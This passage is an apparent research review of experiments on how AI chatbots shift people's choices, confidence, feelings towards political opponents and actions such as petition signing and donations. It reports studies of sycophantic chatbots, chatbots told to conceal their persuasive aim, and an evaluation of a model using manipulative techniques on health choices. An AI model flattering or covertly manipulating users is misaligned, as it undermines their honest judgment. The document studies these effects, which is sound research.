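| | Choices of the generous ten | Choices of the other ten | Choice gap | Average distance from $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | All $2.50 | All $0.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
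| Everyone moderates | All $2.10 | All $0.90 | $1.20 | $0.60 |
| Two in each group change sides | Eight at $2.50, two at $0.50 | Eight at $0.50, two at $2.50 | $1.20 | $1.00 |

The gap shrinks equally in the last two rows. But when people change sides, everyone's choice is as extreme as before, and the twenty choices taken together are the same as without AI. A smaller gap therefore shows that people's first leanings predict their decisions less well, not that anyone became more moderate. Many of the tasks, such as stating the smallest guaranteed payment one would accept instead of a lottery ticket, also have no obvious neutral point from which to measure extremity.

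The gap would also shrink if the chatbot merely confused people and made their answers more random. Conlon and Schwardmann can largely rule this out for the seven tasks with a correct answer, because people's errors there fell by 0.12 standard deviations. Good advice should produce convergence in those tasks, since people who start on different sides of the truth have to move closer together to reach it. The same check is not possible for questions of taste or fairness, which have no correct answer.

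The size of the effect depends partly on three tasks that offered only two options, so that anyone who changed their mind moved across the whole scale. When the researchers replaced these choices with how certain people were that one option was better for them, the estimated reduction in the gap fell to 0.13.

Of 249 experts from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields who made predictions before seeing this result, 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push choices in these tasks further apart. Only 10% expected a reduction as large as the one that occurred.

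The most likely explanation is that people already know the arguments for their own side. Suppose a chatbot gives a user six reasons for the choice she is leaning towards and four against it. If she had already thought of five of the six but only one of the four, she learns one new reason for the choice and three against it, so most of what is new to her opposes her leaning even though the advice as a whole favours it.

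The results count against another possible explanation, that obvious flattery backfires by making people suspicious of their first idea. If it did, more flattery should have drawn choices even closer together, but with the extra instruction the gap was only 0.03 smaller than without AI, which is not a significant difference. Sycophancy did push choices apart, but at ordinary levels other effects of the advice outweighed it. The share of supporting considerations also predicted the results better than flattery did, which fits the conclusion of Rathje and colleagues that selected facts matter more than praise.

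### Surer of what?

Conlon and Schwardmann asked about confidence in two ways and got different results. One way was to ask people how certain they were that their best decision was close to the one they had just made, for example within 10 cents of the amount they sent to the stranger. After people talked to the baseline chatbot, this certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 in the others. On average, people had moved away from their first leaning and were more certain of the choices they made.

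The other question was how certain they were that the right amount was above a fixed threshold, such as $1.50. Researchers can use the answers to calculate a gap in confidence between people who first leaned towards a higher amount and people who first leaned towards a lower one, just as they can with choices.

| Change relative to no AI, in standard deviations | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
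|---|---|---|
| Gap in choices | −0.21 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap in confidence about the direction | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final choice, subjective tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

These estimates adjust for differences between tasks and between people, so the first figure is 0.21 rather than 0.22. The baseline chatbot made people more certain of their decision but not more certain that their initial leaning was right. The more sycophantic chatbot increased both kinds of certainty, but people's choices were no further apart than without AI.

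The results for the more sycophantic chatbot are among the best evidence that sycophancy can change certainty without changing position. The effects on the two gaps differ by 0.15 standard deviations, which is statistically significant even if we treat the two estimates as independent (standard error about 0.05). If only choices had been recorded, the more sycophantic chatbot would have seemed harmless.

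### A chatbot that failed to strengthen views

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* (2026) reports an experiment that seems to contradict the findings of Rathje and colleagues. GPT-4 talked to 1,968 people about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, with instructions to strengthen or weaken their stated views. A control group had a non-political conversation. Talking to the AI about politics lowered people's confidence in their beliefs, and the experiment found no evidence that GPT-4 could raise it.

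A conference abstract by Sevi and Mekik, *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, appears to describe the same experiment, with 1,293 adults across both survey waves. It reports an average fall in confidence of about 4 points and concludes, more cautiously, that GPT-4 reduced confidence more reliably than it strengthened it. The evidence on extremity is also mixed. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found no difference in effect on extremity between chatbots that agreed with people and chatbots that disagreed.

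Both lines of research find that an AI can make people less sure by challenging them, but their results conflict on what happens when it agrees with them. Low statistical precision probably doesn't explain the conflict. An experiment that can detect a fall of about 4 points should usually be able to detect a rise of the same size, and Rathje and colleagues found a rise of 4.04 points. A rise of 1 or 2 points could more easily have been missed.

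A ceiling effect would explain the asymmetry, because people who are already very sure can become much less sure but not much surer. If half of the participants had started at the top of the scale, the others would have had to rise by 8 points to lift the average by 4. But certainty still rose in the experiments on gun control and abortion, where people also tend to be sure of their views. A ceiling effect could explain the conflict only if people were considerably surer about housing and the economy, which seems unlikely. The researchers could check this by analyzing only people who began with moderate confidence.

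The topics also differ in how familiar they are. Most Americans have heard the arguments about guns and abortion many times, but a conversation about housing policy may reveal complications they had never considered, even when the chatbot is meant to be supportive. Both sets of experiments included immigration, so comparing the results for that issue alone would be a good test of whether the choice of topics matters.

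One control group talked about pets and the other had a non-political conversation, but Sevi and Mekik also describe a third condition in which GPT-4 engaged neutrally with participants' views. If people in the comparison group also discussed their political opinions, they may have become surer of them just by expressing them, which would make the effect of the chatbot's agreement look smaller.

The wording of the questions could matter just as much. Rathje and colleagues asked how certain people were of an attitude, while the other experiment measured confidence in a belief. Someone may become more certain that she favours stricter immigration rules but less confident that immigration raises rents. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the same conversations with the baseline chatbot raised the answers to one confidence question but not the other, which shows how easily this could happen.

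Differences between the models and their instructions seem the most promising explanation. A chatbot told to "strengthen" a view might offer encouragement, new evidence, or replies to objections that the user hadn't thought of, and these could have very different effects. The effect of an instruction can also depend on the model. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the extra sycophantic instruction widened the gap in choices by 0.27 standard deviations with GPT-5.2 but by only 0.08 with the older GPT-4o. If GPT-4, which is older still, mostly encouraged people and gave them few facts, the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues suggests that it would have had little effect.

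Researchers could start by counting the supporting facts in the transcripts of both studies, but people who ask for evidence probably differ from people who don't. It would be better to give GPT-4 and a newer model the same instructions, fix the number of facts in advance, and ask all participants how certain they are of their attitude and how confident they are in the beliefs behind it.

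## Experiments on feelings towards political opponents

A chatbot could change how someone feels about people who disagree with her on immigration policy without changing her opinion of the policy. To measure this, researchers ask about people as well as policies, usually with the feeling thermometer, and many then calculate affective polarization.

### One index, several kinds of change

Because the affective polarization index is a difference between two ratings, it falls when people warm to their opponents and also when they cool towards their own side. Take a Democrat who starts by rating Democrats 70 and Republicans 26:

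| | Own party | Other party | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 26 | 44 |
| Warms to opponents | 70 | 36 | 34 |
| Cools towards her own side | 60 | 26 | 34 |
| Warms to everyone | 80 | 36 | 44 |

A Democrat's index falls by 10 points whether she warms to Republicans by 10 points or cools towards Democrats by 10, but she likes Republicans better only in the first case. If she warms to both parties equally, the index doesn't change. The rating of the other party is therefore more useful to someone who wants less hostility between neighbours, though someone who worries about blind party loyalty might welcome a fall in people's ratings of their own party.

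It is also unclear whom people have in mind when they rate "Republicans". Suppose this woman would give ordinary Republican voters 40 and Republican leaders 10. If she thinks of both equally, she answers 25. After ten minutes with a chatbot that talks like an ordinary Republican, she may think more about voters. If they now count for two thirds of her answer, she will rate Republicans 30, even though her feelings about both groups are the same. That five-point increase is about as large as most effects in these experiments. Separate questions about voters and leaders would solve the problem.

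### An opponent who agrees and an ally who doesn't

Kim and colleagues used a chatbot to separate the effects of a person's party and opinions on how others feel about them. In ordinary political conversations, the two go together. A Democrat who talks to a Republican expects to disagree, so it is hard to tell whether her feelings change because of the other person's party or because of what that person thinks.

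Their 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, picked the political issue that mattered most to them and described their position. GPT-4.1 condensed this into a short statement, which participants could correct. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it. Next, they had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers randomized the chatbot's party and stance independently, so a Democrat who opposed tariffs might be assigned a chatbot that presented itself as a Republican and also opposed tariffs.

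Kim and colleagues compared everyone else with people who talked to an ally who agreed with them, because most political conversation is between people on the same side. The table shows the differences in points. Those marked "about" are calculated from the other published estimates.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Warmth to own party | Warmth to other party | Perceived gap between the parties |
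|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agreed | −5.29 | −1.03 | +4.27 | −9.64 |
| Ally who disagreed | −3.12 | −2.28 | about +0.8 | −4.62 |
| Opponent who disagreed | −3.02 | about −0.7 | +2.28 | about −0.9 |

The index averaged 47.5 beforehand, so the agreeing opponent cut it by 11%, mostly by making people warmer towards the other party. The disagreeing ally mostly made people cooler towards their own party, and hardly any warmer towards the other. A newspaper could describe both results as "AI reduces polarization", even though only the first involved people liking their opponents noticeably better.

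Surprisingly, the disagreeing chatbot opponent seemed to improve feelings towards opponents even though it behaved as people expect opponents to. The effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at the 1,456 people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. They suspect that the chatbot's instructions to stay civil explain part of the original result. Excluding people who misread the chatbot makes the groups less comparable, because random assignment alone no longer determines who is in them.

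All these figures depend on the choice of comparison. The experiment had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic or didn't chat at all, so some of the 5.29 points could come from the agreeing ally raising the index.

The last column of the table shows perceived polarization, which is how far apart people think the parties are. Researchers calculate it from the two guesses:

perceived issue polarization = |guess for Democrats − guess for Republicans|

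The perceived distance between the parties can shrink even if the actual distance stays the same. Like affective polarization, it has two components: where people place the other party and where they place their own. After talking to an opponent who agreed with them, people placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own view. After talking to an ally who disagreed with them, they placed their own party 5.4 points further away. We can't tell whether these guesses became more accurate, because each participant rated a different statement and nobody knows how Republicans as a whole would have rated it. A chatbot that pretends to be an agreeable Republican could also make people overestimate how much Republicans agree with them.

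Kim and colleagues measured whether participants' own positions moved away from the neutral point or back towards it, and no chatbot differed significantly from the agreeing ally. The spread of the data implies a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each comparison, so any treatment effect was probably small.

This is unsurprising for the agreeing opponent. Both it and the agreeing ally told people they were right, so the two groups had no reason to end up with different opinions. Participants were also rating a summary of their own view, so most of them presumably started near 100 and couldn't become much more extreme. The disagreeing ally is a better test, since it argued against people and changed how they felt about their party, but it didn't detectably change their opinions on the issue. It may have failed to persuade because it was instructed to play a partisan with a certain opinion,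 whereas the chatbots in persuasion experiments were instructed to change people's minds.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered the questions again in what looked like an unrelated survey. Nearly all the effects had gone. The effect of talking to an agreeing opponent on the index had shrunk to −1.23, with a confidence interval from about −3.4 to 1.0, so a modest effect may have remained. The only clear remaining effect was that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still placed their own party 3.9 points further from their own view. They may have forgotten their irritation but remembered that some people in their party disagree with them.

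People also preferred the conversation that reduced polarization least, which was the one with the agreeing ally. On a five-point satisfaction scale, they rated the disagreeing ally 0.80 points lower. They rated the agreeing opponent only 0.28 points lower, but were noticeably less willing to have another discussion like that one. Anyone hoping to offer the conversations that reduce polarization more outside an experiment would have to persuade people to choose them.

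### Correcting mistaken ideas about the other party

If people have an exaggerated idea of what their opponents think, an opponent can surprise them while still disagreeing with them. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,960 participants in total, on conversations with chatbots that represented a typical member of the other party.

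The second study is the most informative about why feelings change. The researchers asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans about environmentally friendly consumption, for example whether they would accept inconvenience to help the environment. Participants also guessed how members of the other party would answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, Republicans averaged 3.73, but Democrats guessed 2.16, mistaking mild supporters of green products for opponents. Republicans were much more accurate, guessing 3.96 for Democrats, who averaged 4.15.

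Everyone then spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4o chatbot how the other party thinks about environmental policy. Afterwards, their guesses were an average of 0.39 points closer to the truth, and they rated the other party 4.3 points more warmly. Warmth towards their own party fell by only about 1 point, so most of the fall in affective polarization came from warmer feelings towards opponents.

The chatbots were not especially accurate. When the researchers asked the Republican chatbot the same questions, it scored 3.08, well below real Republicans. But its score was still much closer to theirs than the Democrats' guess was, so Democrats who moved towards it became more accurate. If their original guess had been closer, the same chatbot could have misled them.

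Democrats whose guesses improved more also warmed more (a correlation of 0.22). Republicans also became warmer, by about 3.5 points, but their warming was unrelated to how much their guesses improved (−0.01). Better information might explain part of the change in Democrats, but Republicans must have warmed for some other reason, such as having a pleasant conversation.

That study had no control group, so the 4.3 points could include ordinary drift. Two later studies of Democrats suggest that drift isn't the main explanation. In one, 679 people talked to a Republican chatbot, debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, or played Space Invaders. Those who talked to the Republican chatbot then rated Republicans 29.2, compared with 17.0 after the cats and dogs debate and 17.1 after the game. The two control ratings were almost identical, so chatting with an AI doesn't by itself seem to make people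 warmer to Republicans.

In the other experiment, 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes with either the Republican chatbot or the one that debated pets. The Republican chatbot raised warmth by 9.75 points relative to the pet debate. A week later the difference was 1.03 points (confidence interval −0.41 to 2.47). Many people gave ratings at or near 0 in the follow-up, which makes an ordinary comparison of averages a poor fit. In an analysis of ranks, about a fifth of the effect remained, and it was statistically significant. Lira Luttges and colleagues equate the 4.3-point rise in their earlier study to reversing eight years of growing animosity in national surveys. This comparison is a useful guide to the size of the rise, but the national trend has lasted for decades and the effect of a short chat mostly disappears in days.

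The chatbot in this study was also friendlier than the phrase "typical Republican" suggests. The researchers told it to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, admit where its own side gets things wrong and emphasise shared values. Real Republicans and Democrats often do none of this. The researchers used the same instructions in their study of behaviour, but the earlier studies used much plainer ones and still found warmer ratings.

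In the study of behaviour, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes with either an opponent chatbot, which discussed immigration, or the pet chatbot. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes, and had to do what they chose. After the opponent chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% after the pet chatbot (p = .025). This doesn't show that they felt warmer, since people might choose the conversation out of curiosity or because they now expect it to be less unpleasant, but the choice demands more of them than moving a slider.

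Another study, with 608 participants, used the same threat to compare human and AI opponents. On average, people found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of reflecting on death, compared with 5.06 minutes for an AI opponent. The medians were only 3.38 minutes for a human and 3.00 for an AI. A minority who dreaded human opponents therefore produced most of the difference in averages, while the typical participant found the two almost equally unpleasant.

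Lira Luttges and colleagues don't report whether participants' own environmental attitudes changed. Their results therefore show that feelings towards opponents can improve, but not that they improve independently of people's positions.

### Milder views without warmer feelings

People could also become more moderate about an issue without disliking their opponents any less. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether this happens with a chatbot that tried to move people to the middle of a scale, whichever side they started on.

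In the first experiment, 811 Americans rated their support for aid to Ukraine from 1 (stop it) to 7 (do whatever it takes to win), where 4 meant keeping the current level. Walter excluded people who chose 4. One version of GPT-4o then spent six minutes arguing for the middle option. A control version discussed the same topic without trying to change anyone's view.

People who talked to the persuasive chatbot moved 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control group did, and the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank from 1.86 to 1.58. Hardly anyone changed sides. The moderation was still detectable a month later. But the chatbot and control groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked people with a very different opinion on Ukraine, or in whether they thought such people shared their moral values. The persuasive chatbot did make people say that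 they understood their opponents better.

Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make participants feel validated and more confident in their opinion, which makes it mildly sycophantic. People were slightly less certain after talking to the persuasive chatbot than after talking to the control chatbot, but that could be because the control chatbot made people more certain. The 0.39-point difference may also be larger than it would have been in a comparison with no chat.

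The second experiment, on immigration, compared an AI persuader with static text and with human persuaders who could earn a $1 bonus. The AI and the text moved people significantly towards the middle and the humans did not, but the differences between the three were not significant. After talking to the AI, people's agreement that their opponents shared their moral values rose by about 2.9 points out of 100. Their liking for opponents also rose, but this was significant only at the 10% level. When people could share a dollar with someone from the other side, all three groups gave similar amounts, between 20 and 25 cents.

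The human persuaders, who tried to talk strangers out of an opinion for a dollar, moved slightly towards the middle, but they also reported understanding their opponents less and felt slightly more negative about them. These are before-and-after changes without a control group, but they show that people's views can become more moderate while their feelings towards opponents worsen.

### The tone of the argument

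The manner of a conversation might warm people to their opponents, even if persuasion doesn't reliably do so. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel varied the chatbot's manner but kept its task the same. Across two experiments, 1,035 Americans rated their positions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy. GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme position.

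A blunt version was firm and direct, and avoided phrases that signal openness. A "receptive" version, used only in the first experiment, hedged its claims and acknowledged the participant's view. A listening version did the same and also asked questions. The control group chatted about firefighters. Before and after the chat, participants used a feeling thermometer to rate a person who would disagree with them on the issue, and said how well six words, such as "selfish" and "intelligent", described such a person.

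The table combines both experiments and gives the effects in standard deviations. Those marked "about" are differences between the published estimates.

| Comparison | Fall in issue extremity | Rise in warmth | Rise in trait ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening chatbot against control | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Blunt chatbot against control | 0.28 | about −0.32 | about 0 |
| Listening chatbot against blunt chatbot | no significant difference | 0.55 | 0.31 |

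The blunt chatbot made people less extreme by as much as the listening one did, but it also made them feel colder towards those who disagreed with them, at least on the thermometer. After talking to the receptive chatbot, which didn't ask questions, people gave about the same thermometer ratings as after the control chat. Acknowledging someone's view may therefore keep an argument from making them feel colder towards opponents, while asking about it makes them feel warmer.

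The result for extremity depends on combining the two experiments, since the first alone found no significant difference between the groups (p = .236). The result for feelings was significant in the first experiment too. Hruschka and Appel also found that people who had talked to the listening chatbot were more willing than those who had talked to the blunt one to talk to a human who disagreed with them.

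Tone mattered less in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 469 Americans argued with GPT-5.1 in either an adversarial debate or a collaborative discussion. Some argued for their own view while the chatbot opposed it, and others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. Another 58 people wrote an essay without AI.

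People who argued for their own view moved further towards the other side than the devil's advocates did (by 0.20 standard deviations). The gap between how they judged people who agreed and disagreed with them also narrowed more (by 0.21). The researchers had expected the opposite, because playing devil's advocate in classroom debates tends to make people more open-minded. The devil's advocates may have seen little reason to reconsider because a fluent chatbot was supplying arguments for what they already believed. A collaborative tone improved feelings towards opponents only among the devil's advocates.

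Positions and feelings changed together in this study, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that 15% of the difference in feelings could have come through the change in positions. Most of the difference would then have other causes, such as learning that the other side has sensible arguments. But the true share could be larger than 15%, because random error in measuring positions would hide part of the connection. They also measured both outcomes after the same conversation, so the study can't show which changed first.

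Two weeks later, people's feelings towards opponents had cooled again. However, the second session covered new issues, so someone who had argued about postal voting might be judging people who disagreed with her about the war in Ukraine. If she still felt warmer towards opponents of postal voting, the study would have missed it. A third of the participants also dropped out between the sessions.

### How far feelings and positions are separate

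Feelings and positions do seem to dissociate in both directions, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

The first experiment by Walter may have missed a small improvement in feelings towards opponents, because it compared people's feelings only after the conversation, which made the comparison imprecise. Ratings of opponents vary widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 24 points on the very similar thermometer that Hruschka and Appel used. If ratings in Walter's experiment varied as much, a difference would have to reach about 3.3 points to be statistically significant with 811 participants. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the disagreeing opponent raised warmth by 2.28 points, and Walter's comparison would probably not have detected an effect of that size. The effect on positions was easier to detect because Walter measured it as a change within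 each person.

Measurement error alone can't explain why the blunt chatbot reduced extremity but made feelings colder. Unequal reliability is also unlikely to explain why the blunt and listening chatbots affected feelings differently but positions equally. The confidence interval for the difference in positions had an upper limit of 0.20 standard deviations. Even if half of the variation in that measure were noise, correcting for it would raise the limit to only about 0.28, well below the observed difference of 0.55 in warmth.

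The results of Kim and colleagues are good evidence that feelings can change without positions changing, at least for the agreeing opponent. The effect on the index was 5.29 points, while an effect on positions of up to 1.5 points could have gone unnoticed, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The evidence is weaker for the disagreeing ally, which is the more interesting case, because the effect of 3.12 points is close enough to 1.5 that the effects on feelings and positions might not differ.

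These experiments also measured feelings towards different people. Kim and colleagues asked about parties, while Walter asked about anyone who disagrees on a particular issue, as did Hruschka and Appel. A Republican who supports aid to Ukraine may dislike Democrats but get on well with Republicans who oppose the aid. So if feelings towards a party changed in one study and feelings towards issue opponents didn't in another, the two results together would prove very little. Hruschka and Appel's experiments avoid this problem because both kinds of dissociation came from the same participants and questions.

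Demand effects are a bigger worry for warmth than for policy positions. Someone who has just had a civil chat with a "Republican" can easily guess that the next question is meant to show whether she likes Republicans more. Walter found a sign that feelings are unusually sensitive to the survey itself. Before anyone had tried to persuade them, people who knew they were about to talk to another human differed from the other groups in their feelings towards opponents, but not in their positions on immigration.

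Kim and colleagues argue that their design makes such effects less likely, because all four groups did the same task and participants would have had to guess which combination of party and stance the researchers favoured. Participants also cooled towards their own party, which supports this argument, since few people would expect researchers to hope for that. The studies that compared a Republican chatbot with a debate about pets are more vulnerable to these effects, because only one group had reason to think that the study was about Republicans. The difference of six percentage points in how many participants chose to meet a real opponent is some reassurance, but it isn't enough to show that the whole rise in warmth was real.

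Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rapid fading could mean either that people were answering politely or that their feelings really changed and then wore off. Mood could also affect the ratings, since people who have just had an irritating argument with a blunt chatbot might rate almost anyone who disagrees with them more coldly. Researchers could check this by also asking about a group unrelated to the conversation, such as fans of a rival football team. If those ratings fell just as far, the chatbot would have put people in a bad mood without changing how they feel about political opponents in particular.

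## Whether reported attitude change carries over to action

People can move a survey slider out of politeness, with no consequences for themselves, so some researchers also give them a chance to act afterwards, such as by signing a petition or giving away part of their pay. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that many studies rely on what people say they intend to do, and that real choices are stronger evidence.

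But an action is an imperfect measure of attitude, because it also has other causes. Two people who support the carbon tax equally may both sign a ten-second petition, while only the one with a free Saturday joins a march. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, describe a classic model in which beliefs shape people's attitudes, their sense of what others expect, and their sense of whether they are able to act. The importance of each depends on the action. According to Fishbein and Cappella (2006), the intention to have a colonoscopy depends almost entirely on social norms, while the intention to exercise depends on attitudes and on people's confidence that they can do it. A chatbot might therefore improve people's attitudes towards colonoscopies without leading many of them to book one. Kruglanski and colleagues add that, to act, people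 must want a thing as well as like it, and must think it attainable.

The same shift in attitude can also change behaviour more at some points on the scale than at others. Bechler, Tormala and Rucker (2021), in *The Attitude–Behavior Relationship Revisited*, analysed data from 4,101 participants and 321,876 online reviews. They found that behaviour changed little as attitudes went from extremely to moderately negative, but more steeply as attitudes crossed neutral. If the same pattern holds for the carbon tax, moving one opponent from 10 to 25 will change her behaviour less than moving another from 45 to 60.

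### Petitions, money and clicks

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with UK adults, one in September 2025 (8,000 participants) and one in March 2026 (9,950). The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. A chatbot then tried to persuade the person to sign, and was instructed not to reveal this purpose. The conversations took about seven minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

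People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and pressed the button. In the 2025 experiment, they could also donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and click a screen up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for the organisation. They could then redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In the 2026 experiment, they decided who should receive 25p of the researchers' money.

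| Effect relative to the control group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Chose the petition's organisation to receive the charity money | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (8p) | not measured |
| Clicks, out of 100 | +2.3 | not measured |

Participants give up nothing when they choose which charity gets someone else's money, and the effects on giving their own money and effort look modest by comparison. The effect on clicks came partly from the child poverty petition and was no longer significant without it. The effects on signing are large, but the control group had only rated the petition, while the others had spent seven minutes discussing it. Some of the extra signatures may come from that added attention to the petition rather than from persuasion.

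### Effects on support and effects on signing

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. In 2025 they combined five AI models with three sets of instructions to make 15 versions of the chatbot. They found no significant correlation between how much a version raised support and how many signatures it gained (r = 0.05). In 2026 they compared eight persuasion strategies and again found no significant correlation (r = 0.18).

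Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support and the worst for gaining signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, leading them through a series of small commitments by 20.6, and letting the model combine all the strategies by 23.7. Some strategies did not significantly change support.

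These correlations are very imprecise because they are based on only 15 versions and eight strategies. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.55 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate link is quite possible. The results for learning are more convincing. Versions that people said taught them more also raised support more (r = 0.87 in 2025 and 0.85 in 2026), but they did not gain more signatures (r = −0.15 and −0.16). The differences between the correlations for support and signatures are too large to be due to chance. However, people rated both their own learning and their own support, so enjoying a chatbot might have raised both ratings.

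The correlations compare versions of the chatbot. They don't show whether petitions with larger gains in support also gained more signatures, or whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. An exploratory analysis suggests that they mostly weren't. Support rose mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who had. An invented example with 100 people shows how this can happen:

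| | Average support, 1 to 7 | Signatures without persuasion | Signatures with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 supporters | 6.5 → 6.5 | 20 | 35 |
| 50 others | 3.0 → 3.6 | 2 | 4 |

Support rises by 0.3 points on average and signatures rise by 17, but 15 of the extra signatures come from people whose support didn't change. Similarly, in the US election experiment, talking to a chatbot that favoured their candidate mainly made supporters say they were more likely to vote.

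Older research on persuasive messages found a closer match between attitudes and behaviour. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared effects within 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation in messages. A message's advantage over its alternative was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. That is far more evidence than 23 versions of a chatbot can provide. But several strategies in the 2026 experiment aimed directly at action, so they could gain signatures without making a better case for the petition. Attitudes may predict behaviour well when messages differ in how they argue, but poorly when some messages mainly help people to act.

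Experiments with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro also gave mixed results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either talk to the model or read one-sided information cards. On public policy, the model changed more people's views and gained more petition signatures than the cards did, but not significantly more donations. On investments, it changed people's choice of fund and led more of them to stake a bonus on that choice, but not to ask for a financial adviser. On health supplements, it made more people switch sides when instructed to use manipulative techniques, but neither of the two behaviours differed significantly.

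The petition result depends on attitudes more than it appears to, because Akbulut and colleagues offered each participant a petition that matched her final opinion and then counted signatures on the AI's side. Suppose half the participants on each side sign the petition they are offered. If the AI raises the number of people on its side from 50 to 60 in every 100, signatures on that side rise from 25 to 30, although nobody has become more willing to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by offering people the same petition whatever their opinion. They also used real petitions and charities, while Akbulut and colleagues invented theirs.

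### AI against expert persuaders

If providing information changes attitudes more than behaviour, an AI that is better than humans at changing attitudes may not be better at getting people to act. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested effects on both attitudes and behaviour in 18,978 conversations, without telling participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how far each group of humans moved agreement with UK policies on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

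| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain of about one point in persuasiveness was not significant.

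The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The donation experiment is particularly useful because large amounts of information did little to increase petition signing. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave 14.7p more on average than those who talked to a canvasser. An earlier version of the paper reported a difference of 10.8p. In that version, the AI raised 17.2p more than a non-political chat, and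 the canvassers raised 6.4p more.

AI therefore beat canvassers at changing both attitudes and behaviour. But this doesn't show that its success with attitudes would have predicted its success with donations, because the researchers changed its instructions. They told it to provide information about the issue in the policy conversations, but to explain what individual gifts achieve in the donation experiment, an approach that had changed behaviour before. The canvassers may also be better on a doorstep than in a text chat.

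Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including six that its instructions hadn't mentioned. The AI may have used those six anyway, but people may also give a partner who impressed them high ratings on everything, so the ratings are weak evidence about which technique produced the donations.

### What the meta-analysis compared

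Huang and Wang's (2023) meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and compared AI with humans separately for each kind of outcome. AI was less effective than humans at shaping intentions, and did not differ significantly from them on perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour. Some researchers, such as Carrillo and colleagues, cite the meta-analysis for a different claim, that AI is weaker at changing people's intentions than their perceptions and attitudes.

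AI can be worse than humans at changing intentions and still change intentions more than attitudes. This would happen if, for example, humans and AI both moved attitudes by 10 points, but humans moved intentions by 15 points and AI moved them by 12.

The result is also weak evidence about current chatbots, because the meta-analysis appeared in August 2023 and covered virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers only language models and found them about as persuasive as humans on average, but it pooled only seven studies. The newer donation results are a reason not to assume that AI is especially weak at getting people to act.

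### What a weak link means for attitude measures

Attitude ratings are still useful despite the results of the petition experiments. In the invented example above, 40% of supporters and 4% of the others sign without any persuasion, so the rating predicts very well who will sign. But it doesn't predict how many extra signatures the conversation will produce, so even an accurate attitude scale can be the wrong tool for ranking chatbots by their effect on behaviour.

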